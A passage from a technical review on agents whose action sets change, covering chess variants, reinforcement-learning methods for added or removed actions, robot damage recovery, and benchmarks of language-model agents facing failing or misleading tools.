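The agent's knowledge of the rules carried over better than its strategy. In Chess960, it still played legal moves more than 99% of the time, but its rating fell from 115 points above one of the Stockfish versions to 124 points below. In artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, it chose a legal move 90% of the time but Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time.

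Even a low rate of illegal moves can add up over a game. If errors were independent, a player with Horde's 96% rate of legal moves would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only about a fifth of games.

The Lichess results show almost no decline in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, which are less useful there, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. But ratings for different variants come from different groups of players, so they aren't directly comparable.

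In Horde, the network was also at a disadvantage because its input contains the position but not the new way to win. It still won 76 of 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is useful in both games. The study didn't test the same network with search, so it can't show how much of the decline search would have prevented.

### When search repairs a stale policy

The simulator must include the change, at least approximately, or the agent will keep choosing moves that no longer work. Pettet and colleagues added random errors to the simulator's gravity in Cart Pole, and their combined method still outscored AlphaZero in most settings.

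The search must also reach positions where applying the rules reveals the network's errors. The maze has only 64 squares, so a search that can't go in circles soon finds a way through. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, the first two moves can be played in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, so even a search with 1,000 simulations must use the network to choose which moves to examine. Larger searches can also fail, as KataGo's did against the cyclic attack.

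When both conditions hold, search is most useful as an immediate response. In Pettet and colleagues' timings, updating AlphaZero's network took almost nine hours, while their method took 49 seconds with 100 simulations. But retraining happens only once, while search takes time at every decision. If the change is expected to last, an agent can search while a new network trains and then combine search with the new network.

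## Training policies to cope with a changing action set

An agent that can't search before each move needs an adaptable policy. Several methods aim to produce policies that need little or no retraining when the action set changes. There is evidence that most of these methods can handle new actions. The evidence on lost actions is more limited and comes mainly from agents that had time to relearn.

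An ordinary policy network has one output for each action it was trained with, so it has no output for a new action. If two actions swap places, it keeps using the old order. Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel (2020), in *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement*, give the example of a robot that follows its owner. If one of its tracks jams or someone fits a new motor, its controller no longer matches its body, and engineers usually have to train a new controller even though the task is the same. Their experiments only add and remove inputs, such as sensors.

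### Choosing an effect instead of an action

A policy can cope with a changing action set if one component chooses an effect and another chooses the action to produce it. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues built such a policy in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2020). A decision network takes the situation as input and outputs a short list of numbers that represents an effect. A mapping network converts those numbers into one of the currently available actions. When new actions are added, only the mapping network needs new parameters.

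The agent learns these numbers from its own moves. After each move, a third network takes the situations before and after it and outputs a list of numbers, from which the mapping network predicts the action that the agent took. Training adjusts both networks until most predictions are correct. This training doesn't use rewards, so it tends to need much less experience than reinforcement learning. Whenever the action set grows, the agent first updates the mapping and then improves the decision network with an ordinary policy gradient method.

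Chandak and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by having only some of the possible actions:

loss ≤ γ × ρ × ε × R / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward, and ρ measures how quickly an action's results change as the numbers representing it change. The bound holds only if ε is the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The paper defines ε using only the available actions, but under that definition, having two nearly identical useless actions would guarantee nearly perfect play. The formula compares the best policies with and without the missing actions, so it bounds lost capability but not adaptation shortfall. It is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is informative only if the nearest substitute changes the probabilities of the next states by about one percentage point or less.

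They tested the method on a maze with 256 possible movements and on two simulated recommendation systems, one with 1,498 video tutorials and one with 1,843 software tools. They split the actions randomly into five equal groups and made one more group available at each stage. The better of the method's two versions scored almost twice as high as an agent that relearned from scratch at each stage, and almost twice as high as one that added new outputs to its old network. But it was already ahead before the first addition, so part of its advantage comes from handling large action sets well, whether or not they change.

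The agent doesn't need a description of the new actions, but it has to try them. Chandak and colleagues don't expect the method to work if the new actions have nothing in common with the old ones. They suggest that it could also handle removals by choosing the available action whose effect is most similar to the missing one's, but they didn't test this. The most similar action could be a poor substitute. For example, if a character in a platform game loses its long jump, a slightly shorter jump is the closest match, but it might drop the character into a gap that the long jump would have cleared.

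### Using new actions without retraining

In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) set out to train a policy that could use unfamiliar actions immediately, which requires information about those actions in advance. In their puzzle game CREATE, the player places tools such as ramps, fans and trampolines to steer a ball to a target. For each of 2,111 tools, they recorded 1,024 short paths of a test ball that hit the tool from different directions and at different speeds. A network then compressed each tool's recordings into a description of 128 numbers.

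The policy then uses one function, f, to score every available action from its description c(a) and the current situation s:

π(a | s, A) = exp(f(c(a), s)) / Σ exp(f(c(a′), s)), summed over the actions a′ in A

The policy has no separate output for each tool, so it can handle any number of tools in any order. In training, the agent received a random selection of tools in each episode and a bonus for varying its choices. About half of the tools were used for training, a quarter for choosing the settings and a quarter for the final test.

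Jain and colleagues also tested the method on navigation with five-step moves, towers built from 810 shapes, and recommendations from 10,000 products. In CREATE, a new network trained on one set of unfamiliar tools needed about 3 million steps to perform as well as their policy did with no practice on those tools. A conventional network trained on the old tools and given a new output layer still needed more than 1 million steps. The policy's performance fell gradually as the test tools became less like the training tools, but it still did reasonably well with whole classes of tools it had never used, such as fans and conveyor belts.

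In one comparison, they trained an ordinary policy on the old tools and, at test time, replaced its choice with the new tool whose description was most similar. This policy did well with the tools it had trained on but poorly with new ones, because tools with similar descriptions weren't always equally useful for the task.

The method has a weakness that these tests wouldn't reveal. The function f scores each action without information about which other actions are available. In the earlier two-state example, the agent should stay in the first state if Up is missing in the second, but the scores for Stay and Go in the first state wouldn't change if Up were missing. The policy can therefore choose well among the actions available now and still move to a state where it needs an action that is missing.

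This approach also requires someone to collect all those recordings before the agent encounters the new action. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) addresses how to do the same with less information about each action.

### Keeping old skills when actions come and go

An agent may lose an action temporarily, for example while a robot awaits repair. It must then learn to manage without the action but also remember how to use it. Pan and colleagues designed their action-adaptive continual learning method to help agents do both.

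Like Chandak and colleagues' method, it has a policy that outputs an effect and a decoder that turns the effect into an action. Each time the action set changes, the agent first explores without rewards to update the decoder, and then resumes ordinary training. The decoder gains outputs for new actions and masks the outputs of missing ones. To protect what the decoder already knows, its training includes a penalty:

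penalty = (λ / 2) × Σ F × (new parameter − old parameter)²

F is large for parameters that strongly affected the decoder's predictions with earlier action sets, so those parameters change least.

They tested the method in an empty grid world with three, five or seven actions. The smallest set contained "turn left", "turn right" and "forward", and the larger ones added sideways and diagonal steps. Agents trained for 3 million steps with each set, in either increasing or decreasing order. At the end, they played with all three sets. These are average scores over ten runs:

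| Training method | Actions added | Actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Action-adaptive method | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary continued training | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Replay of old experience (CLEAR) | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Access to all three sets throughout | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The final test exaggerates the difference between removal and addition, making removal look far more damaging. Agents whose action sets shrank had most recently practised with three actions, but much of their final score came from playing with five and seven again. Their low scores therefore partly reflect forgetting how to use actions they had regained. Pan and colleagues also measured how much earlier training helped with a later set before the agent had practised with it. On this measure, the action-adaptive method scored 0.57 when the sets grew and 0.60 when they shrank, so it coped with removal about as well as with addition. Ordinary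 continued training scored 0.48 when the sets grew and 0.39 when they shrank.

Harder games left much more room for improvement. When the action set shrank in Bigfish, where a fish grows by eating smaller fish, the method averaged 10.0. The next best method averaged 3.0, and an agent with access to every action set throughout averaged 24.8. In Atlantis, where the player defends a city with three cannons, the method averaged 32,818, the next best 19,541 and the agent with full access 296,949. The agents with full access were tested on the same action sets, so having fewer actions can't explain why the others scored so much lower.

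In their formal description of the problem, Pan and colleagues assume that the best policy gives each remaining action the same probability before and after a change. The probabilities have to add up to one both times, so this is possible only if the best policy never used the removed actions. Their own example, a cleaning robot that can no longer drive forward, doesn't meet this condition, but their training method doesn't rely on the assumption.

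### Added and shuffled actuators

A policy that treats neighbouring actions as similar can also be flexible, but it then depends on the order of the actions. In *Breaking the Grid*, Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) tested this with distance-guided reinforcement learning (DGRL), which they designed for very large action sets. The actions have numbered positions, and the policy network outputs a point that may lie between them. The program samples actions near that point, and a second network estimates their Q-values and picks the best.

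In their maze, the agent moves by selecting from a row of actuators. The smallest version has four selections with five options each, or 625 combinations. Hoppe and colleagues trained DGRL and an older method, dynamic neighbourhood construction (DNC), on this maze and then changed the actuators without retraining. The table gives median scores over ten training runs, and −4.95 means that the agent failed to reach the goal in 100 steps:

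| Change after training | DGRL | DNC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 9.57 |
| Two actuators added | 8.28 | −4.45 |
| Four actuators added | −4.48 | −4.95 |
| Eight actuators added | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Actuators shuffled | −4.95 | −4.95 |

A third method, Cacla, never reached the goal even in the original maze. DGRL's score fell by 14.53 points after the shuffle, and the whole fall is adaptation shortfall, as with any reordering.

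DGRL coped with two extra actuators only when the actuators were in a logical order. In a version of the maze where the order was random from the start, DGRL learned that order and scored 9.50, but failed as soon as two more actuators were added. Even in the orderly maze, the change may have altered existing actions as well as adding new ones. If the actuators remained evenly spaced around the agent, going from five to seven would have reduced the angle between neighbours from 72 to about 51 degrees, so most of the old actuator numbers would have corresponded to new directions. Hoppe and colleagues didn't test removing actuators.

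### Working out what actions do during play

The policies in that maze chose their moves from the current state alone, so they could not detect that the actuators had been shuffled. An agent that can also see its recent moves and their results could work out the new order. If five actions are shuffled and their effects are visible and predictable, trying four of them is enough to identify all five.

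Algorithm distillation trains networks to learn in this way. It starts with records of many simpler agents learning different tasks. A transformer learns to predict each agent's next action from the record up to that point. Because the agents in the records get better with practice, the transformer learns to improve as its own record grows, without any change to its parameters.

The original version of Algorithm Distillation has a fixed number of outputs. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) introduced Headless-AD, which removes the output layer. The program gives each action a random list of numbers. The network outputs its own list, which the program compares with the lists for the available actions. The random lists change during training, so the network can't memorise what any of them means and has to infer it from the record of play.

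The researchers trained the network on records of Q-learning agents that searched a dark room for a hidden goal. They then tested it with new actions, larger action sets and actions whose meanings had changed. The network adapted to sets of different sizes without losing performance, while ordinary algorithm distillation couldn't handle a set larger than it was built for.

Headless-AD must be given the list of available actions, but not a description of what they do. It needs a large collection of training records, and it has to use some moves to test its actions, which could lose a game where one wrong move is fatal. These tests also differ from a case where an action fails halfway through a game, when much of the agent's record would be out of date.

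Later work has concentrated on extending the technique to more kinds of task. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) used algorithm distillation to train a single model across several domains. They describe moving beyond toy tasks and single domains as an open challenge and present their model as a first step.

### Retraining part of the network

If a change is permanent and the agent can get some practice, retraining part of the old network may be enough. In *From Video Game to Real Robot*, Karttunen, Kanervisto and colleagues (2020) trained agents in the video game Doom to find a red pillar in a room by moving forward or backward and turning left or right. They then replaced these controls with 24 combinations of speed and turning for DQN and two continuous controls for PPO.

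They compared several ways to reuse the old network. The table shows the range of final success rates across three original agents, each retrained five times:

| Method | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer, everything else frozen | 99–100% | 95–98% |
| Whole network retrained from its old parameters | 54–100% | 32–53% |
| Old network frozen, new layer translates old actions into new ones | 66–100% | 30–32% |
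| New network | 99.5% | 56% |

Replacing only the output layer was the most reliable choice. With DQN, its main benefit was faster learning, as it took 15,000 to 20,000 steps to learn the task well, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for a new network. Translating the old actions may have worked badly because the new layer received only the old network's outputs for four actions and had to map them to a much more detailed set of controls.

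Karttunen and colleagues then moved a DQN agent to a real wheeled robot. After four to five hours of practice, the agent succeeded every time in one run and 80% of the time in another, where it kept reversing away from the pillar.

In a separate test in Doom, the researchers disabled one or two of the four original actions and retrained the output layer. The agent relearned the task within 20,000 steps when it lost a turning action or the ability to reverse, but it never did so without "move forward". The researchers attribute this failure to the agent's lack of memory, because to reach the pillar in reverse it has to turn its back on the pillar and remember where it was. A player with a memory could still do the task, so the failure counts as an adaptation shortfall if the comparison agent has a memory and as lost capability if it doesn't.

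Even a successful agent of this kind is useless at first. Its new output layer starts with random parameters, and the DQN agents in these experiments began by choosing every action at random, then gradually did so less often over the first 7,500 steps. Acting randomly is acceptable in an empty room but could be dangerous for a damaged robot near a staircase.

### A humanoid without arms

Barg, Veith and Hammer (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did a similar comparison with a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. They removed its arms, which reduced its motors from 17 to 11 and its sensor readings from 367 to 270. The table shows the average number of steps before an agent reached a score of 4,900, over three runs:

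| Body | Starting point | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| With arms | New network | 290,593 |
| With arms | Fully trained network | 117,532 |
| Without arms | New network | 266,980 |
| Without arms | Old inner layers, all retrained | 256,923 |
| Without arms | Old inner layers, frozen | 150,745 |
| Without arms | Whole old network plus extra layers, all retrained | 164,805 |
| Without arms | Whole old network, frozen, plus extra layers | Never |

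Freezing the inner layers again worked well and cut training time by 44%. Freezing the whole network and adding layers around it failed completely, much as Karttunen and colleagues' translation layer did with PPO.

The agent in the second row kept its arms and started with a fully trained network, but it still took 117,532 steps to reach the threshold. Restarting the learning algorithm therefore probably accounts for most of the 150,745 steps that the best armless agent needed. The missing arms account for only about 33,000, although that figure is very rough because there were only three runs.

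New networks learned to walk about as quickly without arms as with them, so the humanoid seems to have lost little capability. Barg and colleagues point out that losing more important body parts might require a different way of walking. A broken motor would also leave the humanoid with a limp arm to carry, whereas here the arms disappeared.

### Robots with damaged legs

Some years earlier, robotics researchers had found faster ways for robots to recover from damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a collection of thousands of gaits. When they damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg, it tried a gait that had worked well in simulation, measured its speed, and used the result to update its predictions for similar gaits. It found a good way to walk in less than two minutes, without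 being told what was broken.

In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the results of a robot's movements, and the robot used those predictions to plan. They trained the network under many different conditions so that, after conditions changed, a small update from the last few moments of experience would make its predictions accurate again. A small legged robot could then keep following its path after it lost a leg. This is a form of search in which the robot updates its own simulator, so nobody has to supply the new rules.

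Both methods handle sudden physical damage, which the tests of action descriptions and in-context learning don't cover. Most of the work comes before the damage, in building the collection of gaits or training under varied conditions.

### Training several ways to succeed

Cully and colleagues' robot recovered quickly because it had already learned many ways to walk. Ordinary training does not reward an agent for learning more than one. Strengthening the entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out action probabilities, is a simple way to encourage variety.

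In theory, a strong enough bonus also solves the problem of poorly learned fallback actions. If β is the size of the bonus, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q / β), where Q is its Q-value with the bonus included. Suppose three actions end the game and are worth 10, 6 and 0 points. With a β of 2, the agent picks them 88%, 12% and 0.6% of the time. If a mask removes the best action, the agent picks the second-best 95% of the time.

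This protection lowers the agent's score by about half a point per game while all three actions are available, because the agent sometimes picks the worse ones. With a β of 0.1, it would lose almost nothing, but it would pick the second action so rarely (about once in 10^17 games) that it would never learn that action's value. The bonus also can't correct Q-values calculated as if a missing action will be available later.

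An agent can instead learn several complete strategies. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for making its strategies different from one another, but only when a strategy scored close to the best possible. After a change, the agent tries each strategy and keeps the one that works best. They tested the method on simulated walking robots with obstacles, outside forces and motor failures, and found it generally more robust than training with an entropy bonus alone. The agent needs no information about the failure, but it needs a few attempts, and at least one of its strategies must work without the failed motor.

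Balloch found more limited evidence that variety helps in a comparison of exploration methods. In one test, a simulated walker's thigh became longer after 10 million training steps. The two methods that adapted best were DIAYN, which trains an agent to develop skills that an observer can tell apart, and NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's parameters. NoisyNets doesn't train separate skills, so distinct skills may not be why DIAYN adapted well. The walker also kept all of its motors, so the test didn't change which actions were available.

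A more direct way to prepare an agent for missing actions is to train it without them. When Jain and colleagues stopped varying the selection of tools between episodes, their agents scored higher in training but did worse with unfamiliar tools, because they had learned to rely on particular ones. Removing the entropy bonus had a similar effect in the recommendation task. In Kujur's poker experiments, by contrast, training with random removals helped modestly at most against an attacker. Practice can teach an agent to use a substitute, as with the tools in CREATE, but it can't help when none of the remaining actions is a good substitute.

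## Language-model agents whose tools fail or change

A language-model agent receives a written list of its tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "send an email", and calls one by writing its name. Developers can therefore add or withdraw a tool by editing the list, without changing the network. However, the agent's habits in choosing tools may be out of date. These habits come partly from training and partly from the current session, in which a tool that has worked ten times may stop working.

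A tool can disappear from the agent's list of tools, much like a masked action. It can also stay on the list but return an error. Or it can return a wrong answer that looks normal, which may give the agent no reason to try anything else.

### Missing and misdescribed tools

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. They made one change at a time to the user's request, the written procedures, the background information or the tool list. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks, and the average losses were 22% and 26% of the original score.

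Xu and colleagues measured the effects of different edits to the tool list for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool lowered its success rate by 5.3 percentage points, while giving a tool a false description lowered it by 21.1. In one case, a file reader was falsely described as working only on certain types of file. They suggest that false descriptions do more harm because the tool still runs and produces no error. This is plausible, but there were only 19 cases of each kind, so the drops amount to a net loss of one task and four tasks respectively. The model also attempted each task only once, so chance could explain much of the difference.

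They also read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed after a change of any kind. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

### Retrying, switching and stopping

If tools fail at random, an agent that blindly repeats every call can look robust because the failure happened to clear up. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, avoided this by deciding in advance what each episode would require:

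- The original tool can still do the job, so the agent should retry after a failure.
- One tool is blocked throughout, but another can do the same job. For example, the agent can search for a product by name when the product details tool is blocked.
- Every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

Calls to unblocked tools also go wrong 40% of the time, but no more than five times per episode or twice in a row for the same tool. Six kinds of failure, such as timeouts and login errors, produce an error message and prevent the action. Three others let the action go through but return incomplete, outdated or false information.

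Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of customer service and function-calling tasks. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, though some of the smallest falls could be due to chance. In the largest fall, Qwen3-4B's success rate on one set of retail tasks dropped 46.7 points, from 71.9% to 25.2%. MiniMax-M2.5 lost between 8 and 27 points. Newer versions of these models have since come out.

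They then tried two remedies. The first was a "tool memory", a text that tells the agent which tools can replace which, when to retry or stop, and how often it has recovered from each kind of error. The second was reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three kinds of episode. These are the success rates on 402 retail tasks that the agents hadn't trained on:

| Model | No failures | Failures, no remedy | Memory | Reinforcement learning | Both |
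|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.3% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 26.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.3% | 37.4% | 41.4% |

For the smaller model, memory recovered 16.8 points, reinforcement learning recovered 6.3, and the two together recovered 20.7. The larger model gained much less because it had performed better to begin with, and both models ended up at about 41%. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so the gains from reinforcement learning are less certain than those from memory.

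Much of the memory's benefit came from advice that the researchers had written in advance. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the list of substitutes and the recovery rules raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 10.5 points, while recovery statistics alone raised it by 1.7. Updating the statistics after each task helped further, but the updates relied on the benchmark's check of whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed agent may not have.

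The failure rate was deliberately high. When 95% of calls worked normally, the agent with neither remedy succeeded on 53.2% of tasks and the agent with both succeeded on 62.2%, close to its score without failures.

The study doesn't show whether agents learned when to give up. Chen and colleagues trained agents on the episodes with no remaining route but didn't test them on these, because the benchmarks' graders give no credit for stopping.

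### Wrong answers without an error message

Tool memory helped most when the agent could see that something had gone wrong. With server errors, it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 6% to 31%. With false information, it lowered the rate from 34% to 29%, though adding reinforcement learning raised it to 40%.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, studied this difference with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A tool could fail with an error message or return a wrong answer, either once or for the rest of the task. The researchers worked out every valid route in advance. If a permanent fault blocked the only route, the correct response was to stop.

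Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and three Qwen models. Even when warned that tools might fail, the models recovered far less often from silent faults than from faults that came with an error message. For temporary faults, they recovered from 81% of those with an error message and about 28% of silent ones. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and about 18%. The researchers attribute the difference to the models trusting tool output too much.

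In Chen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the untreated agent did better with silent faults than with error messages. One likely reason is that the silent faults in these tests left the action intact, so an agent could miss the fault and still complete the task.

Larger models don't seem to recover much better. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in ordinary success but only a 5-point rise in recovery. However, six models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

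### When a different group of tools becomes reliable

In a standard psychological test, people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and psychologists measure how long they keep following the old rule. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts this test to tools. In the main experiment, an agent arranges meetings over 90 turns of conversation. It has 15 tools that all find a free time and take the same inputs, divided into three groups of five. Only one group works at any moment, and tools in the other groups return only a failure message.

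The first group works for 15 turns and the second until turn 40. Ye then continues the same conversation in three ways: the first group works again, the third works for the first time, or the second keeps working. The last version is a control that shows how the agent would have done without another change. Each version splits again at turn 65.

Ye measures how many tasks the agent completes and what share of its calls go to the working group. "Set-shifting accuracy" multiplies these shares across the periods after each change. The table compares the control with the switch to the third group at turn 40, over 16 runs per model. The last two columns average accuracy over all the schedules:

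| Model | Tasks completed, control | Tasks completed, third group | Calls to the third group | Accuracy | Accuracy with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 23% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks after the switch but had one of the lowest accuracies, because it kept calling the broken groups along with the working one. An agent that called every group once per turn could complete every task, but its accuracy after two changes would be 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11. Accuracy therefore reflects efficiency more than success. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved much like GPT-5.5 and completed 99% of tasks after the switch.

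The weaker models more often left out the group of tools that worked altogether. In one DeepSeek run, the agent called two tools from the first group, noted "All failed" and drafted an email proposing a time it got from a time zone tool. It did much the same for the next 25 turns.

Old habits explain only some of these failures. DeepSeek had clearly settled on the second group in 12 of its 16 runs, and when it later missed the third group in those runs, it went back to the second. MiMo had settled on the second group in only two runs, so most of its failures began before it had formed a habit.

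The instruction in the last column was to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch groups as soon as a tool failed. It greatly helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek but made little difference to the other two models. It gives the agent most of the solution, so it tests whether a model can follow a good strategy rather than find one. In a few runs with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, clearer error messages indicating that a tool was temporarily unavailable did not improve accuracy.

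*AdaExploreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a hidden rule changes without notice, points to the same weakness. Models often reasoned well from useful evidence but had trouble recognising that earlier evidence no longer applied.

### How much of the loss was avoidable

In Ye's test, one group always worked and the agent could try several groups in a turn, so it had lost no ability to complete tasks. The falls in completion are therefore entirely adaptation shortfall. The other tests are harder to interpret because a task can become more difficult while remaining possible. For example, if a shop's only price tool returns a believable wrong price, even an excellent agent may not notice.

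A lower limit on the shortfall is still possible. If the same model scores higher with a warning or some training, it could have avoided at least that much of the loss:

| Model and change | Before | After | After, with help | Total loss | Shown to be avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mixed failures | 64.3% | 20.1% | 40.8% | 44.2 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, temporary errors | 77.0% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 28.0 | 26.5 |
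| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, temporary silent faults | 71.3% | 6.8% | 43.3% | 64.5 | 36.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, temporary silent faults | 56.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% | 47.0 | 0 |

The help for Qwen was memory and reinforcement learning, and for the other models it was a warning in the prompt. With the warning, Claude recovered nearly all of its loss from temporary errors. MiniMax recovered none of its loss, but that loss may still have been avoidable, because Gemini succeeded much more often on the same tasks with the same kind of fault. The warning may not have been enough help for MiniMax.

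Xu and colleagues also tried to keep every task solvable, but they relied partly on a language model to check that a route to a solution remained. This check is weaker evidence that a task is solvable than listing the routes or guaranteeing that one tool works.

The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines the two kinds of loss. The player must collect three keys and leave through a door while hazards spread and some observations are wrong. Every 100 steps, the player's actions can also become less reliable or more expensive. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B each won at most half of their games at every board size.

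Some games may have been impossible to win, although Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe the games as solvable. The standard map guarantees only two keys, and the third has to come from a hidden square or from special tiles that produce a key at most half the time. The test also provides little evidence about unreliable actions. The researchers never tested that change alone, and most successful games probably ended before actions became unreliable, since they lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, apart from Qwen3's single win.

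### Working out the legal moves in chess

A language model can try to work out the legal moves from the rules of a game, without an action mask. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models available in February 2026. In its chess matches, the model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an invalid move, it was told only that the move was invalid, and it had three more attempts before it lost the game.

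The two Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 needed more than five, and often more than ten. Ten retries in a game of 40 moves would mean that one attempt in five was invalid. These counts include badly formatted moves, so they don't measure knowledge of the rules alone. Still, they imply error rates far above the less than 0.1% that Mészáros and colleagues' specialised network had in ordinary chess.

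Only about 10% to 20% of the weaker models' retries came in the first half of the game, where memorised openings probably helped. Later, a common mistake was to leave the king in check. Check often makes normally reasonable moves illegal. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) also found that illegal moves were most common in unfamiliar positions, where GPT-5 with moderate reasoning proposed an illegal move 12.4% of the time.

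A model can know the legal moves and still play badly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 models, the models could ask for a list of legal moves, but only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat a player that moved at random. Those results are now a year old.

### Telling a model about the rules

Language models cope better when the rules stay the same and only the description of them changes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested this with disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. In one, the squares became the numbers 1 to 9, arranged so that every winning line added up to 15. The models played about as well as they did at ordinary tic-tac-toe, whereas the maze policies described earlier failed completely when their actuators changed places. But the models often recognised tic-tac-toe in the milder disguises, so they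 may have used memorised strategies.

A written explanation can also help with unfamiliar rules. In the puzzle games of *Witness* (2026), a model normally has to discover the rules by playing. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.8 when the prompt stated the rules, 34.1 points higher than when it gave general advice of the same length. Another model still had substantial difficulty when given the rules.

Neither test removes a move from a game that the model already plays well. The closest case is Werewolf in Game Arena, where villagers try to identify two hidden werewolves and a Doctor protects one player from attack each night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight roles in 500 games where the Doctor could protect itself and 500 where it could not. The villagers' win rate was 73.4% with self-protection and 72.4% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

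The Doctor probably had little use for the lost option. Under the standard rules, the villagers' best plan was for the Seer, who can discover other players' roles, to reveal itself at once and for the Doctor to protect the Seer every night. A later set of rules blocked that plan by also barring the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row. The win rate fell from 60.6% to 56.7%, but the speaking and voting order changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to that restriction. The same model also played the werewolves, who could adapt to the new rules too, so these win rates don't isolate how well the Doctor adapted.
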